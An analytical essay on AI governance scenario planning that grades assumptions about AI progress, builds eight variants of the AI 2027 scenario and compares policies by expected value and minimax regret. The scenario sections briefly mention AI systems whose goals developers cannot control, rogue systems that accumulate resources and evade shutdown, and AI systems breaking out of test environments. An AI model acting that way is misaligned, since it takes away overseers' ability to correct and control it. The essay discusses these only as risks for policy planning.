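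The second version looks doubtful. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that AI made large gains on difficult science and mathematics questions during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. The speed contest also shows how far efficiency can improve. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time needed to train its small model to the same standard on the same hardware from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder gives the total speed-up as 33-fold, or nearly sixfold a year if it took about two years. This rate is a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because savings found by a crowd working on one tiny model may not carry over to large ones.

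How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute behind today's most dangerous model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, in about 15 months a developer could match that model while staying below the reporting threshold. This would take just over two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and nearly six if it improved by a factor of one and a half. A five-year rule is reasonable at the slowest of these rates but would be badly out of date at the other two, unless somebody lowers the threshold.

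The first version holds up better. METR's finding about Anthropic means only that compute did not start growing faster, which is compatible with compute contributing to progress at a steady rate. Ord's objection itself depends on a larger training run having produced a better model. If efficiency improves for everyone, the developer with the most compute can still be ahead, so export controls may preserve a lead even as last year's capabilities come to require little compute.

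### How far ahead the leaders are

A country that slows down its own companies or guards their model files against theft is relying on their lead to last long enough. Theft matters less if rivals can soon build the same models themselves. Public test scores show very small gaps between the top models. In the index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. As the title indicates, the order changes with the subject. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

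These models come from only two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their scores are weak evidence of how quickly a Chinese developer or a publisher of free models could follow. The scores may also understate how far ahead the leading developers are. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and 80,000 Hours describes them as better than anything the public has seen. A rival could match the best public model and still be well behind the best one in use. Test scores can also make a follower look closer than it is, because developers sometimes tune their models to the tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that such gains do not always carry over to real use.

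McCandlish's reason for the redactions is also relevant. If describing what is speeding up Anthropic's research would help others, part of the company's lead consists of ideas, which are easier to leak than data centres are to copy. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the claim also fits the worry in Plan A about leaked algorithms.

This assumption also depends on how far AI speeds up research. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the follower's. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the follower is now 18 months behind at its own pace. If the follower can speed up its own research with models that the leader sells or gives away, the gap will grow less or even shrink. Someone who argues for a slowdown because AI research is accelerating should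 therefore explain whether they expect followers to speed up too.

### How soon the economy changes

The government that invested in data centres needed demand to arrive before the chips aged, and a retraining scheme has to start before workers lose their jobs. Spending on AI has grown quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

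Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns 80 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 20 and grows tenfold. Together they grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. An official who extrapolates the combined trend assumes that the faster-growing company can keep growing tenfold a year once it is the larger one.

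Revenue shows what customers will pay, which matters directly to an owner of data centres, but it shows much less about jobs. A new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade companies to hand work over, as *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues. AI developers have fewer such doubts. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month. Forecasters should not expect a hospital or a tax office to adopt AI nearly that fast.

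The evidence on employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no general loss of jobs, but employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If AI caused this gap, a scheme for new graduates is already urgent, but one for the whole workforce is not. However, these occupations may have been hiring less for other reasons, such as a downturn in the software industry, and the gap alone doesn't show whether AI caused it.

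### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its expert panel in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 2047. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for a different milestone, AI that can replace all of a leading company's software engineers.

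The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher bar than replacing one company's programmers. The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050. Plan A's date of 2030 for superintelligence applies only if no international deal slows the companies down. Someone could expect automated programmers by 2028 and AGI much later without contradiction, if they think law, medicine and management will be harder to automate than code.

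Definitions don't explain the whole gap. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation, which changed some people's minds. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that the report has made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of it within a year at about one in three, according to 80,000 Hours. Both are informed, but they were already among the most worried, and much of the evidence that changed their minds is hidden. A planner should treat the forecasts from the panel and the AI Futures Project as a sign of how wide the range is, because averaging them would give a date in the late 2030s that neither group believes in.

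### Grading an assumption

Four grades are enough to record where an assumption stands:

- Supported: measurements from different sources point the same way, and their known errors are too small to change the decision.
- Contested: measurements exist, but they conflict or experts disagree about what they mean.
- Unmeasured: nobody has published a suitable measurement, though someone with access could make one before the decision.
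- Unmeasurable in time: the evidence will arrive only after the government has had to choose.

An assumption often has to be split into separate claims before anyone can grade it. If a measurement is missing, a government can pay for it or require companies to provide it, but if no answer will come in time, the government has to plan for several possible answers.

| Assumption | Best evidence | How it could mislead | Grade in late November 2026 |
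|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays fast | Time horizons and OpenAI's research tasks have both risen quickly | Tests run short of hard tasks, models cheat, and reliability may improve more slowly | Supported so far for tasks that are easy to check, contested for work that needs judgement |
| AI speeds up AI research enough to feed on itself | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace | One company, hidden evidence, and a possible one-off jump | A speed-up: contested only in size. A self-feeding one: probably unmeasurable in time |
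| Training compute tracks capability | Larger runs still help, but efficiency is improving quickly | Savings on small models may not carry over to large ones | Contested, and doubtful for a fixed threshold that has to last five years |
| Leaders are hard to copy | Two companies' public models have nearly equal scores | The best models are unreleased, and followers may tune theirs to the tests | Unmeasured for the lead that matters most, between the best models each side has in use |
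| Economic effects come quickly | AI revenue is growing several-fold a year, and young workers in exposed jobs are doing worse | Revenue is not productivity, and hiring can fall for other reasons | Supported for spending on AI, contested for jobs |

The grade for self-feeding research follows from the earlier example. The first three years' worth of progress take 21 of the 24 months, so a government that waits for three clear observations has about three months left. Whether it should act sooner depends on the downsides of acting early, but a government that waits for proof is betting that the speed-up will level off.

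The grades also need dates. In August 2026 a careful analyst could have cited Anthropic's statement that its research had not doubled in pace, but by November Anthropic had withdrawn that statement. Without a date, an official cannot tell whether a grade comes from before or after such a change.

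## How to turn one scenario into a set of alternatives

A government probably cannot learn in time whether AI research will feed on itself, so it needs plans for both answers. Two or three questions like this already produce more futures than most officials want to read about. The usual way to get from one detailed scenario to a short list of others has seven steps:

1. Take the load-bearing assumptions behind the scenario or plan.
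2. Keep the few that are both uncertain and consequential for the decision.
3. Define two opposite outcomes for each, clearly enough that somebody could later say which one happened.
4. List every combination of outcomes.
5. Drop the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Merge the ones that call for the same policy.
7. Write out the rest as stories.

*A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fazer, a Finnish food company, used a similar method. Its planners collected 15 assumptions that senior managers agreed the business was making, then worked with the management team to cut them to three or four. Within two months they had about six alternative futures, and they later dropped a few that were not distinct or relevant enough.

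Fazer first asked what would happen if its sales or margins fell sharply. These questions were about damage to Fazer, not its outside causes, and they did little to broaden anyone's thinking. Asking whether the supply of raw materials could change worked better, and led to a scenario where climate change ruins crops and the countermeasures fail. A government would repeat Fazer's initial mistake if it started by asking "what if our AI law fails?"

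### Eight versions of *AI 2027*

Suppose a government has to decide how to oversee the AI systems that companies use in-house, and the only scenario it has is *AI 2027*. The scenario makes dozens of assumptions, so the government's planners need a way to choose among them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, cut a list of 25 factors to nine by keeping those that would change major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It left out job losses because they largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes, and a shortage of training data because that matters mainly by slowing progress. By the same reasoning, planners can leave out the electricity supply in *AI 2027*. They can also leave out the date, since they can move the whole story back three years without changing its plot. They should try this with every finished scenario.

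Three assumptions remain, each with an opposite:

- AI research feeds on itself. By the end of 2030, AI makes the leading company's research at least ten times as fast. Otherwise the speed-up levels off below that.
- A rival is close behind. China's leading developer is less than a year behind the American leader. Otherwise it is at least a year behind.
- AI goals are hard to control. Developers can't reliably give their most capable systems the goals they intend. Otherwise they have methods that work, and can show that they do.

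The cut-offs are judgements, and they affect how soon each question is answered. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI can make the whole process three times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about two times, and possibly as high as three, so CFG's question may be answered soon while the one about a tenfold speed-up stays open. The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or in progress. When research runs at ten times its old speed, a rival six months behind is missing five years of progress at the old pace. The definition here uses calendar time because the government wants to know how long the leader could pause before a rival catches up.

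Three assumptions with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Research feeds on itself? | Rival close? | Goals hard to control? | What the government faces | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Two countries rush ahead with AI that neither controls | The race |
| Yes | Yes | No | Each country has a very powerful AI that obeys it, and fears the other's | The standoff |
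| Yes | No | Yes | One company has a dangerous AI and time to deal with it | The long lead |
| Yes | No | No | One company has an obedient AI far beyond anyone else's | The long lead |
| No | Yes | Yes | Competing firms sell useful AI that sometimes goes badly wrong | The accidents |
| No | No | Yes | One country's firms sell useful AI that sometimes goes badly wrong | The accidents |
| No | Yes | No | Competing firms sell useful, reliable AI | Ordinary progress |
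| No | No | No | One country's firms dominate the market for useful, reliable AI | Ordinary progress |

All eight scenarios are internally consistent. A rival can keep up with an accelerating leader by stealing its models, as China does in *AI 2027*, and it can remain far behind when AI progress is slow if it can't get enough chips. In this example, we can therefore shorten the list only by merging scenarios.

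The race and the standoff have to stay separate scenarios because they call for nearly opposite policies. In the race, the AI systems threaten both countries, so both have a reason to stop together. In the standoff, the main danger to each country is the other, and a government that stops alone may leave itself defenceless.

If the leader's closest rival is far behind, one policy works whether or not the AI is hard to control. An inspector who can delay a system gives researchers time to fix a dangerous one and makes it harder for a company to use an obedient one to seize power. The leader can accept the delay and still stay ahead, so the two combinations form a single scenario, the long lead.

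If advances in AI do not speed up further AI research, a lead of a few months affects sales more than it affects the balance of power. The rules for in-house systems can then be the same whether the rival is close behind or far behind, so only two slow scenarios remain. In one, the government needs strict testing and a way to investigate accidents, and in the other it can mostly leave companies alone.

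CFG would also have removed the accidents, leaving four scenarios. It discarded combinations in which nobody has automated AI research or solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, because it considered weaker systems less dangerous when their goals are wrong. But Open Frontier, a scenario in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), combines slow progress with rogue AI systems that accumulate resources and evade shutdown. AI systems had also broken out of their test environments by the summer of 2026, well before any tenfold speed-up. The accidents should therefore stay in the set when the policy is about in-house systems.

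A different policy question would produce different merges. A ministry deciding on chip exports cares a great deal about how close the rival is, even if research is slow, and may care less about whether companies can control their systems. It could ignore that third assumption and keep four scenarios, one for each combination of fast or slow research and a near or distant rival.

The easiest way to write each new scenario is to change one event and follow the consequences. For the long lead, OpenBrain could catch the Chinese spies in February 2027 before they copy its model. China's developer, already short of chips, falls further behind as OpenBrain speeds up, and the gap is two years by October. The committee deciding what to do with Agent-4 can no longer argue that China leaves it no choice, and it could hold the system back for six months at little risk. But OpenBrain's investors are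 impatient, and the officials on the committee find that no law lets them insist on a delay. This need for legal powers is easy to miss in the original scenario, where everyone is focused on China.

It also helps to work backwards from an outcome. Ramírez and colleagues describe a workshop at Unum, a British insurer, where the organisers handed out cards with the opposites of the company's assumptions. For example, the opposite of "AI creates highly skilled jobs" might be "AI displaces workers on a large scale." Groups then had to work out how events could plausibly lead to a given outcome in 2040. Unum kept its original expectations in the final set, alongside three alternatives. *AI 2027* should likewise remain one of the five, because the exercise adds alternatives to it without refuting it.

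### Five published sets

CFG used its method to write *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The British set also has five, and revises a set that the Government Office for Science made in 2023. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, described eight worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), also describes eight futures. Brandt and Segal instead asked experts to place the world of 2035 on two scales. Their work for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is called *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

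| Set | Uncertainties | Result | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six, each scored from 1 to 5 | Five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off | Left out |
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no factors | Five scenarios with two endings each | Considered and rejected |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Three questions with two answers each | All eight combinations | Recommended |
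| Pavel and colleagues | One or several developers of AGI, and four outcomes for world power | All eight combinations | Left out, with scenarios chosen for their impact |
| Brandt and Segal | Two scales from 0 to 100 | Four worlds, with the experts' answers plotted across them | No odds for each world, but the answers show what experts expect |

Teams that started with many combinations had to discard most of them. For its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science gave five uncertainties two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

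CFG's nine factors gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Nobody can judge 512 futures one at a time, so its team looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes that did not belong together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations at once. CFG published four such rules. Two of them overlap and together remove three-eighths of the total, another removes a quarter of what is left, and the last an eighth of the remainder:

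512 × 5/8 × 3/4 × 7/8 = 210

Getting from 210 futures to about ten meant grouping similar ones and deciding which ones the set had to include, so even this fairly formal procedure depended mostly on judgement.

Some of the rules also depend on judgement. CFG left out futures with powerful open models (which anyone can download and modify) and no large-scale misuse. It thought that futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the others unlikely. Leaving them out is risky for a government deciding whether to restrict open models, because a restriction will look wise if the models cause serious harm in every scenario. The final set is less one-sided than the rule suggests, because in one ending of Plateau open models spread widely and the damage stays manageable.

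Another rule removes worlds in which one developer leads everyone by a year while the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American but not if it is Chinese, so the rule also removes a future that Washington and Brussels might want to think about. Writing out every rule in words, along with the reason for it, makes such mistakes easier to catch.

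### How many axes, and how finely to divide them

Planners usually call the chosen uncertainties axes, because two of them make a simple chart with four corners. People can remember four worlds, and two axes are enough for a survey or a short meeting. But two axes can hide the difference that matters most. When the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios, it separated job losses from AI adoption in response to peer reviewers' comments. Augmented Growth now scores 4 for adoption and 2 for displaced labour, while Transformation Economy scores 5 and 4. On adoption alone, these two futures look much the same, although unemployment is stable in the first and at recession levels in the second.

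Sullivan and Feldman sort futures into eight worlds by asking whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. They have no axis for whether anyone can control the AI, so the race and the standoff would fall into the same world. They suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, they would drop the possibility of more limited progress and could add an axis separating beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. There would still be eight worlds, because the four without superintelligence would disappear and the other four would each split in two.

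CFG's compromise seems best for most purposes. It built its scenarios from nine factors but presents them on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. CFG concedes that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. This does little harm because the chart is meant only to orient readers.

Two opposite outcomes per axis are easier to work with than a range. Six axes with two outcomes each give 64 combinations, while six with five points each give 15,625. Opposites also stop people from settling on the middle of every scale. Sullivan and Feldman accept that reality may lie in between, and suggest using probabilities to account for this. Partial Chinese investment, for example, would raise the odds of China catching up.

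That works if a policy becomes steadily better or worse along the axis, but some policies work best in the middle. A retraining scheme is pointless if AI displaces nobody, useful if it displaces one worker in twenty, and overwhelmed if it displaces half. A planner who looks only at the two extremes would reject the scheme. The axis needs a third point when a policy could behave like this. The Government Office for Science uses three points for AI progress, which can slow, continue or take off. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether progress will accelerate or plateau, which leaves no obvious place for steady improvement.

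The survey by Brandt and Segal offers a way to check whether two opposite scenarios suit a question. They asked 362 people how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected AI to spread. The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, and only 10 per cent were near the midpoint. An average would describe a future that few of them expected, so two opposite scenarios make sense here.

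More than 80 per cent of respondents put the chances of coherent governance, with countries agreeing on common rules, in the lower half of the scale. An axis can still be worth including when most respondents lean the same way, if one plausible event would overturn the consensus. Here, more than 70 per cent said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The answers also depend on who received the survey. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older, and the oldest group was much less likely than younger ones to expect concentration.

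### Whose decisions belong in the scenarios

The British scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own policies in them. Otherwise the test would be circular, because a plan to negotiate a treaty will look good in a scenario that already assumes the treaty succeeds.

The answer to Sullivan and Feldman's question about copying depends partly on policy, since they acknowledge that American export controls affect how hard it is to catch up. If officials test export controls in a scenario where catching up is hard, the controls may seem unnecessary even though they may be the reason it is hard. It would be cleaner to ask how hard copying would be without the controls, and then add them as a policy.

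Pavel and colleagues did the opposite. They chose centralised or decentralised development as an axis partly because American policy can influence it, and they wanted policymakers to see where their choices might lead. This approach is useful for persuading a government that it has a choice, but less useful for finding out which choice is better.

Their other axis is more of a problem for testing a policy, because it describes outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because somebody halts it. A policy meant to keep America ahead cannot fail in a scenario defined by American success. The RAND scenarios are better used to find assumptions, by starting from an outcome and asking what it requires. In one scenario, AGI developed in several countries favours the United States, and Pavel and colleagues list the conditions for this: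 American research stays ahead, allies help to restrict chips, developers can control AGI, and being first brings a lasting advantage. They say it is unclear whether the last condition holds.

A sensible rule is to treat the decisions of whoever commissioned the scenarios as policies to test, and everyone else's decisions as outside events. For example, a treaty between the United States and China is an outside event for Portugal but partly a choice for the United States.

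Leaving out a government's own decisions makes some scenarios less believable. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, there are large protests, and AI becomes the decisive issue in British politics, yet the government introduces no policy in response. This is acceptable in a baseline for comparing policies, as long as readers don't take it as a forecast of what ministers would do.

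### Whether to attach probabilities

Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, check each proposal against it, and then hedge against the worlds that would do the most harm. Intelligence agencies would watch for changes and update the probability of each world. Without these probabilities, a government would struggle to decide how much to spend preparing for an unlikely disaster.

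Most scenario builders refuse to give probabilities. Ramírez and colleagues ask only that a scenario be plausible, because they think nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. CFG wanted readers to examine each future and the decisions leading to it instead of debating which was more likely. Another worry is that officials will stop reading any scenario marked "5 per cent", and those may be the ones they have thought about least. Pavel and colleagues looked for futures that might be improbable but would have very large effects.

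Even when the probabilities are left out, many readers will treat the five scenarios as equally likely. In the *AI 2027* example, four of the original eight combinations had self-accelerating research, and after the merging, three of the five scenarios do. Giving each scenario equal weight therefore puts the chance of self-accelerating research at 60 per cent, whereas giving each combination equal weight would put it at 50 per cent. The chance rises only because the slow futures were easier to merge.

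Whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to the scenarios depends on how the set was built. The British scenarios overlap by design, and the real future may contain parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities could not add up to 100 per cent. The five versions of *AI 2027* come from a complete grid, so exactly one of them must come true in outline, and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

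Probabilities should be estimated for a scenario's outline, not its detailed story. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that research speeds itself up, a 60 per cent chance that a rival is close and a 50 per cent chance that goals are hard to control. If these are independent, the race scenario, which requires all three, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9 per cent. The published story, with its stolen model, its whistleblower and its 6–4 vote, is far less likely. It is reasonable to write the scenarios first, so that nobody can dismiss one for its low probability, and to estimate rough probabilities for the outlines later, when comparing policies.

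### Common faults

Readers given an odd number of scenarios tend to settle on the middle one, particularly if it is pleasant. In Augmented Growth, the third of five scenarios in the British set, AI keeps improving rapidly without a takeoff, the economy booms, unemployment stays stable and most systems are secure. The Government Office for Science reasonably added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and the scenario includes a warning that the jobs and security may not last. Even so, a busy department could easily adopt it as the official forecast.

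Wack's team at Shell dealt with a comfortable scenario by listing the miracles it needed. The same can be done with Augmented Growth, which depends on several things happening together. AI accidents have to be bad enough to make allies agree on safety standards without doing lasting damage. Computing power has to be scarce enough to keep people in their jobs but plentiful enough for a boom. Companies have to use AI mainly to produce more instead of cutting staff. Each is possible, but a minister who sees them listed is less likely to treat the scenario as the safe assumption.

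Axes that move together cause a different kind of trouble, because a tidy grid makes all its corners look equally real. Sullivan and Feldman note that China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving, and that it would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. If their three questions were independent and every answer equally likely, each world would have a 12.5 per cent chance. Suppose instead that China races in 90 per cent of the futures with superintelligence. Each of the two worlds in which it holds back would then have a chance of

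0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 per cent

Dropping unlikely combinations helps, but it can also remove a future that policymakers need to consider. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. Its two scenarios with the lowest capability score 1 and 3 for adoption, and the two in the middle score 4 and 5. It acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or public opinion got in the way. A finance ministry that counts on AI for economic growth needs to consider that possibility, but none of the five scenarios covers it.

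One way to decide which corners to keep is to look for an event that would break the correlation between the axes. In Brandt and Segal's survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and more than 70 per cent thought it would make countries' rules more alike. Fifty-three per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would also concentrate AI, but the same share thought it would make the rules diverge. Concentrated AI could therefore come with either similar or divergent rules, so both corners should stay.

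The hardest fault to notice is an assumption that every scenario shares. All eight RAND futures assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so they cannot help anyone decide whether preparing for AGI is worth the money. In the British scenarios with high adoption, the UK keeps its access to foreign AI models, so a plan to build British computing capacity as insurance against losing that access would look wasteful.

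The five versions of *AI 2027* share a weakness, because in all of them an American company leads and nobody matches it with a small fraction of its compute. To find such assumptions, a planner can list every statement that is true in all the scenarios and give the list to somebody who did not help write the scenarios. If the policy depends on a statement that could plausibly be false, the set needs another scenario in which it is false. For *AI 2027*, that might be a scenario in which a small team, unknown to any regulator, finds a way to train a dangerous system on a few hundred chips.

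## How to compare interventions across scenarios

Scenarios help a government choose only if someone works out how each policy would do in each scenario. The results usually go in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. For the data centres, the entries could be sums of money. Most AI policies affect safety, growth and freedom, which have no common unit, so analysts generally settle for scoring each policy in points.

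### A table with invented payoffs

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies and considering three scenarios, in which AI progress is fast, medium or slow. Under strict control, it requires a license to train the most capable systems and limits what those systems may do. Under adoption first, it keeps the rules light and pays hospitals, firms and ministries to start using AI quickly. Under state capacity and monitoring, it hires specialists, tracks what the leading companies are doing and prepares to intervene, but doesn't restrict anyone yet. The points measure how much better or worse each policy does than leaving things as they are, which scores 0.

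| Policy | Fast progress | Medium progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict control | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Adoption first | −10 | 5 | 8 |
| State capacity and monitoring | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Strict control prevents a disaster if progress is fast, but mostly hinders people if it is slow. Putting adoption first works well if progress is slow, but if it is fast, dangerous systems spread through workplaces before anyone can control them. Capacity-building does a moderate amount of good in every scenario.

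Whatever decision rule the government uses, it can rule out any option that does worse than some other option in every scenario. Here that removes doing nothing, since capacity-building beats it in all three scenarios. The other three policies stay. However, capacity-building isn't the best policy in any scenario, so a minister who planned for only one scenario would never choose it.

### Expected value

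The most familiar rule is to multiply each payoff by the probability of its scenario, add up the results and choose the policy with the highest total. Suppose medium progress has a 20 per cent chance and fast progress has a chance of p, which leaves 0.8 − p for slow progress. The totals are then

strict control: 10p + 2 × 0.2 − 6 × (0.8 − p) = 16p − 4.4

adoption first: −10p + 5 × 0.2 + 8 × (0.8 − p) = 7.4 − 18p

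capacity-building: 4

Capacity-building has the highest expected value when the chance of fast progress is between about 19 and 52.5 per cent. Above that range strict control does better, and below it the better choice is adoption first. Two ministers who put the chance at 25 and 45 per cent therefore don't need to resolve that disagreement before choosing a policy.

Such wide margins are useful because the available probability estimates are unreliable. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists and ten superforecasters estimated how likely automated AI research would be to cause a rapid acceleration, given various hypothetical test results. In a group of 18, one person changing their estimate from 10 to 90 per cent shifts the average by more than four percentage points. CSET's report on its 2025 workshop calls for preparatory action now, even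 though the experts disagreed about the odds. That makes sense if, as in the table, preparation is the best choice across a wide range of probabilities.

The payoffs can matter more than the probabilities. If strict control scored 6 in the fast scenario instead of 10, perhaps because some developers would move abroad, it would need a 70 per cent chance of fast progress to beat capacity-building. The −10 for adoption first is also disputable. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be a hundred times worse would enter −1,000, and adoption first would then beat capacity-building only if the chance of fast progress was below about 0.3 per cent. Because the choice of that number largely determines the decision, several people should score the table separately and compare their entries before anyone calculates a total.

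Expected value also treats all points as interchangeable, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 points cancels out a certain gain of 1. Many people would accept that trade-off for money but not for a catastrophe. They need to either give the catastrophe a much larger negative score or use a different rule.

### Smallest maximum regret

A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that scenario. In the fast scenario the best score is 10, so capacity-building, which scores 4, has a regret of 6.

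| Policy | Regret if fast | Regret if medium | Regret if slow | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict control | 0 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Adoption first | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| State capacity and monitoring | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The rule is to find how far each policy falls short of the best choice in each scenario, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is capacity-building. This rule suits a government that expects harsh questions afterwards, because it limits how large a shortfall critics can point to.

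People can use this rule without agreeing on probabilities, but it does not incorporate even good evidence about them. If the chance of fast progress were only 1 per cent and that of medium progress 20 per cent, adoption first would have an expected value of 7.2, compared with 4 for capacity-building, but its maximum regret would still be the highest of the three. Similarly, strong new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research would justify raising the probability of the fast scenario but would not change the regret table.

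Another problem is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose an official suggests an emergency shutdown, in which the government seizes the largest data centres and switches them off. It scores 20 in the fast scenario, −10 in the medium one and −20 in the slow one. Because the best score in the fast scenario is now 20, regret there rises to 16 for capacity-building and 10 for strict control. Strict control's maximum regret is still 14, from the slow scenario, and this is now the lowest of any option. The maximum is 28 for the shutdown and 30 for adoption first.

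The rule now prefers strict control to capacity-building, although neither policy has changed and the shutdown is far from being chosen. Any new option that scores more than 18 in the fast scenario, and badly enough elsewhere, would have the same effect. A lobbyist who wanted strict control could therefore improve its chances by proposing an extreme option. To guard against this, the government can settle the list of options before anyone scores them, leave out those it could not carry out, and repeat the calculation with each option removed in turn. Expected value doesn't have this problem, since a policy's total depends only on the scores in its own row.

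### Good enough everywhere

A government may care more about avoiding an unacceptable result than about getting the best one. It can set a minimum score and keep every policy that reaches it in all scenarios. If the minimum is 0, meaning that a policy must never be worse than doing nothing, only capacity-building passes. If the minimum is −6, strict control also passes, and the rule doesn't rank the two. If the minimum is 5, no policy passes.

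This works well where a natural minimum exists, such as keeping hospitals open or staying able to pay the state's debts. Elsewhere, people can choose the minimum that gives the answer they want. The rule also treats a near miss like a disaster and ignores everything above the minimum, so a policy that scored 40, 40 and 4 would be no better than one that scored 4 throughout. Each added scenario also gives a policy another chance to fail, so if planners keep adding far-fetched ones, they may be left with only policies that do very little.

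The three rules agree on capacity-building as long as the chance of fast progress is between 19 and 52.5 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected-value rule favours strict control, which scores 5.2, but the other two rules still favour capacity-building. Ministers then have to decide whether an average gain of 1.2 points is worth a 20 per cent chance that progress is slow and strict control does real damage.

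### Export controls in eight worlds

Real policies seldom come with numbers, but analysts can still judge them one scenario at a time. Sullivan and Feldman do this for several American policies in their eight worlds, including export controls on AI chips. They explicitly judge the controls only in the four worlds where China is racing to the frontier. The other four entries in the table are inferences from their general advice for those worlds.

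| World | Superintelligence in reach? | Catching up | China | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce, at every layer of the chip supply chain |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Inferred: keep them, as part of protecting the American lead |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
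| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Inferred: at best a way to lengthen a short lead |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Valuable, provided they don't hinder the spread of American systems abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Inferred: less urgent, since the lead is comfortable |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Inferred: little use, since the contest is mainly over sales |

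Counting the worlds in which the controls look useful, which is most of them, is a poor way to decide because it treats all eight as equally likely and equally important. Comparing the size of the possible mistakes is more informative. In World One, a government without controls could give a rival a lasting military and economic advantage. In World Seven, a government with controls loses sales and influence while China copies the technology anyway. If those descriptions are right, the controls do fairly well by the regret rule. However, the essay includes no payoffs to check this against, and Sullivan was national security adviser when the United States introduced its broad chip controls in 2022, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

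In World Three, the three axes are not quite enough to judge this policy, because the verdict also depends on why catching up is easy. American controls achieve almost nothing if China can make good chips, but a chip shortage still slows China down if it relies on stolen models or on distillation (training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one).

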